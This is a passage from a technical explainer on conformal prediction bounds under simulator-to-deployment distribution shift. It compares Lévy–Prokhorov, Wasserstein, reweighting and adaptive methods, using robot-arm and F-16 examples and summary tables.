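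Now suppose the robot arm's real table is 1 centimetre higher than the simulated one, which raises the box's whole path by 1 centimetre and changes nothing else. The simulated table always has the same height, so no deployed run matches any simulated run. The total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, and no f-divergence budget on trajectories gives a finite bound. Yet the distances to the target and the inspector change by at most 0.01 and the speed doesn't change, so the robustness falls by at most 0.01. If the simulator runs certify a robustness of at least 0.04 with some probability, the deployed arm's robustness is at least 0.03 with the same probability.

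A budget on scores could still be small here because the two score distributions overlap. But the engineer would have to estimate that budget, whereas they can check the centimetre with a tape measure.

### Budgets on displacement

Transport distances turn this idea into a shift budget by pairing each simulated trajectory with a deployed one and measuring how far apart the two are. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest $\lambda$ for which some pairing keeps the two trajectories in every pair within $\lambda$ of each other. For safe planning, *When Environments Shift* uses the more flexible Lévy–Prokhorov budget, which allows the trajectories in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pairs to be arbitrarily far apart. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) derives the conformal correction for this budget. It reduces to a total variation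 budget of $\epsilon$ when $\lambda=0$ and to an ∞-Wasserstein budget of $\lambda$ when $\epsilon=0$.

If the score changes by at most $k$ for each unit of displacement, a budget of $(\lambda,\epsilon)$ on trajectories becomes a budget of $(k\lambda,\epsilon)$ on scores. The corrected bound is then

$$C_{\lambda,\epsilon}=R^{(m)}+k\lambda,\qquad m=\big\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon)\big\rceil,$$

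where $R^{(m)}$ is the $m$th smallest calibration score. To prove this, take any threshold $c$. If a simulated run has a score of at most $c$ and its deployed partner is within $\lambda$, the partner's score is at most $c+k\lambda$. At most a fraction $\epsilon$ of pairs break this rule, so coverage at $c+k\lambda$ in deployment is at least the simulator's coverage at $c$ minus $\epsilon$. Averaged over calibration sets, the simulator's coverage at $R^{(m)}$ is at least $m/(K+1)$, and $m$ is large enough to leave $1-\delta$. Aolaritei and colleagues use a slightly stricter rank, and they prove that without sampling error no lower threshold works for all shifts within a budget on scores.

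The correction uses a higher quantile level for the fraction of probability mass that can move anywhere and an added margin for the displacement. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* likewise distinguishes conformal prediction, which raises the level, from Wasserstein optimisation, which adds a margin to the value. Raising the level moves the threshold very little where calibration scores are dense and too far where they are sparse, while the size of a margin doesn't depend on their density.

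For the F-16 on a level path, with a perfect forecast and five uncertain heights, several pairs $(\lambda,\epsilon)$ correctly describe the change in the score distribution. The table lists three of them, for $\delta=0.2$ and a large number of calibration runs.

| Displacement $\lambda$ (feet) | Fraction $\epsilon$ | Feet subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.007 | 6.2 |

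The smallest sufficient bound for this shift is 6.0 feet, and the middle row matches it to one decimal place. Wider noise raises many scores slightly and few by much, which a mixed budget describes better than total variation does. In practice the engineer wouldn't know which pair is best, but any valid pair chosen before looking at the scores gives a valid bound. The bound is infinite when $\epsilon\geq\delta$, as with total variation.

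The score $-\rho^\phi(X,0)$, used for a certificate before deployment, has $k=L$. A runtime score also contains a forecast, which changes with the observed states. If the network can magnify a displacement by a factor $M$, the direct score has $k=L(1+\max(1,M))$. For a large network, $M$ can be enormous or unknown, which makes the margin useless. Aolaritei and colleagues had this problem with image classifiers. A Lipschitz constant estimated from the data gave a rather loose bound, so they set $k=2$ instead, which worked in their tests but has no guarantee.

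Those tests added noise of increasing strength to every pixel of handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet photographs, and corrupted up to 5% of the labels. The target was 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-square corrections both maintained it. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the chi-square sets were much larger on MNIST. The comparison isn't quite even, because the chi-square budget was tuned separately for every shift, while one value of $k$ was used throughout.

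A small change in the inputs doesn't always move trajectories by a small distance either. If an unstable system amplifies a deviation by 5% per step, 1 centimetre at the start becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps. A gripper that misses a box by a few millimetres leaves it on the table, while in the paired simulated run the box reaches the target. The fraction $\epsilon$ can cover a few such runs, but the engineer has to know how many to expect.

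### Average displacement

The 1-Wasserstein distance averages the displacement over all pairs, so it is finite even when a few runs move a long way. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use it because total variation ignores where two score distributions differ. If $M_0$ is the largest density of the simulator's scores and $W$ the 1-Wasserstein distance between the score distributions, coverage changes by at most

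$$\sqrt{2M_0W}.$$

The way to lower coverage by $\eta$ with the least transport is to move the scores just below the threshold to just above it. These scores extend at least $\eta/M_0$ below the threshold, so they move at least $\eta/(2M_0)$ on average, and the total transport distance is at least $\eta^2/(2M_0)$. Setting this equal to $W$ and solving for $\eta$ gives the square root in the bound.

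For the five uncertain F-16 heights, the average displacement of the scores is 0.59 feet and their density is at most 0.20 per foot. These values give a bound of 49 percentage points on the change in coverage, which would reduce an 80% guarantee to 31%, while the actual loss is 11 points. Limiting only the average displacement is a poor way to specify the shift for a safety monitor, because the bound must allow for all of the displacement happening at the threshold.

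*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) replaces the square root with the product $M_0W$, which is 0.12 here. However, this product bounds the change in coverage averaged over many thresholds, and an engineer uses only one. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance between joint distributions to bound a coverage gap integrated over the inputs.

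### Combining weights with a budget

Ai and Ren (2024) treat two parts of a distribution shift separately. They reweight the runs to correct for the change in inputs, and use an f-divergence budget for the remaining change in how outcomes depend on inputs. For example, an engineer could reweight for a known change in weather and use the budget to cover a suspected small error in how the simulator models the aircraft.

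If the weights are exact, the correction follows from the results above. Let $\mathcal{D}_w$ be the simulator distribution reweighted to the deployment inputs, and suppose $D_f(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_w)\leq\epsilon$. The engineer computes the weighted quantile at level $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$ instead of $1-\delta$. Average coverage under $\mathcal{D}_w$ is then at least $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$. By the convexity of $g$, average coverage in deployment is at least $1-\delta$, as in the proof for the robust quantile.

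The table compares four bounds for the earlier example of calm and windy flights, with $\delta=0.2$ and plenty of calibration runs. We assume scores are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 foot on calm flights and 5 feet on windy ones. The last column assumes that only the share of windy flights changes, from 20% to 50%.

| Method | Feet subtracted | Deployment coverage |
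|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantile | 1.1 | 72% |
| Weights | 1.8 | 80% |
| Weights and a total variation budget of 0.05 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Total variation budget of 0.194 without weights | 9.5 | 99% |

The total variation between the score distributions is 0.194, and a correction based on that number alone subtracts 9.5 feet. If we added 0.05 for possible simulator errors, the sum would exceed $\delta$ and the bound would be infinite. Using weights to correct for the known part of the shift subtracts 0.7 feet, and protecting against the unknown part subtracts another 0.9 feet.

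Xu and colleagues combine weights with the Wasserstein distance. The weights remove the part of the distance that comes from changed inputs, and a penalty during training reduces the rest. On six data sets, where the test data were an unknown mixture of several training sources, the method reduced the gap between actual and target coverage to 3.2%. Its prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. It needs training data from several sources that together resemble deployment, and it doesn't guarantee the target coverage because a gap remains.

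### Feedback after each run

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. After each deployed run $t$, the engineer checks whether the bound held, sets $e_t=1$ if it failed and $e_t=0$ if it held, and updates the failure probability used for the next run to $\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$ with a small step size $\gamma$. This makes the next bound more cautious after a failure and slightly less cautious after a success. The share of failures over $T$ runs then differs from $\delta$ by at most $(\max(\delta_1,1-\delta_1)+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, whatever the data. With $\delta_1=\delta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.01$, that is 0.081 after 1000 flights and 0.008 after 10,000. The guarantee covers only this long-run average and doesn't protect any particular flight. For example, a monitor that gave an infinite bound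 on four flights and an impossibly optimistic one on every fifth would have the same average. The method also needs the true robustness at the end of every flight, which the engineer doesn't learn if a safety override changed the rest of the flight.

### What each method requires

The table lists what each method needs in addition to simulator runs. "Average coverage" is an average over calibration sets and deployed runs.

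| Method | Assumption about the shift | Additional data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence budget | Divergence at most $\epsilon$ | None if $\epsilon$ comes from known tolerances | Average coverage at least $1-\delta$ |
| Weights, exact | Only the inputs' distribution changes, and every deployed input can occur in the simulator | The density ratio of the inputs | Average coverage at least $1-\delta$ |
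| Weights, estimated | The same | A sample of deployment inputs, without scores | $1-\delta$ minus half the average error of the weights |
| Lévy–Prokhorov budget | All but a fraction $\epsilon$ of trajectories move by at most $\lambda$ | None if $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ come from known tolerances, but a Lipschitz constant for the score | Average coverage at least $1-\delta$ |
| Exact weights with an f-divergence budget | After reweighting, divergence at most $\epsilon$ | The density ratio of the inputs | Average coverage at least $1-\delta$ |
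| Adaptive conformal inference | None | The outcome of every deployed run | Long-run share of failures close to $\delta$ |
| Calibration on deployment runs | Later runs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones | Complete deployment runs, at least 4 for $\delta=0.2$ | Average coverage at least $1-\delta$ |
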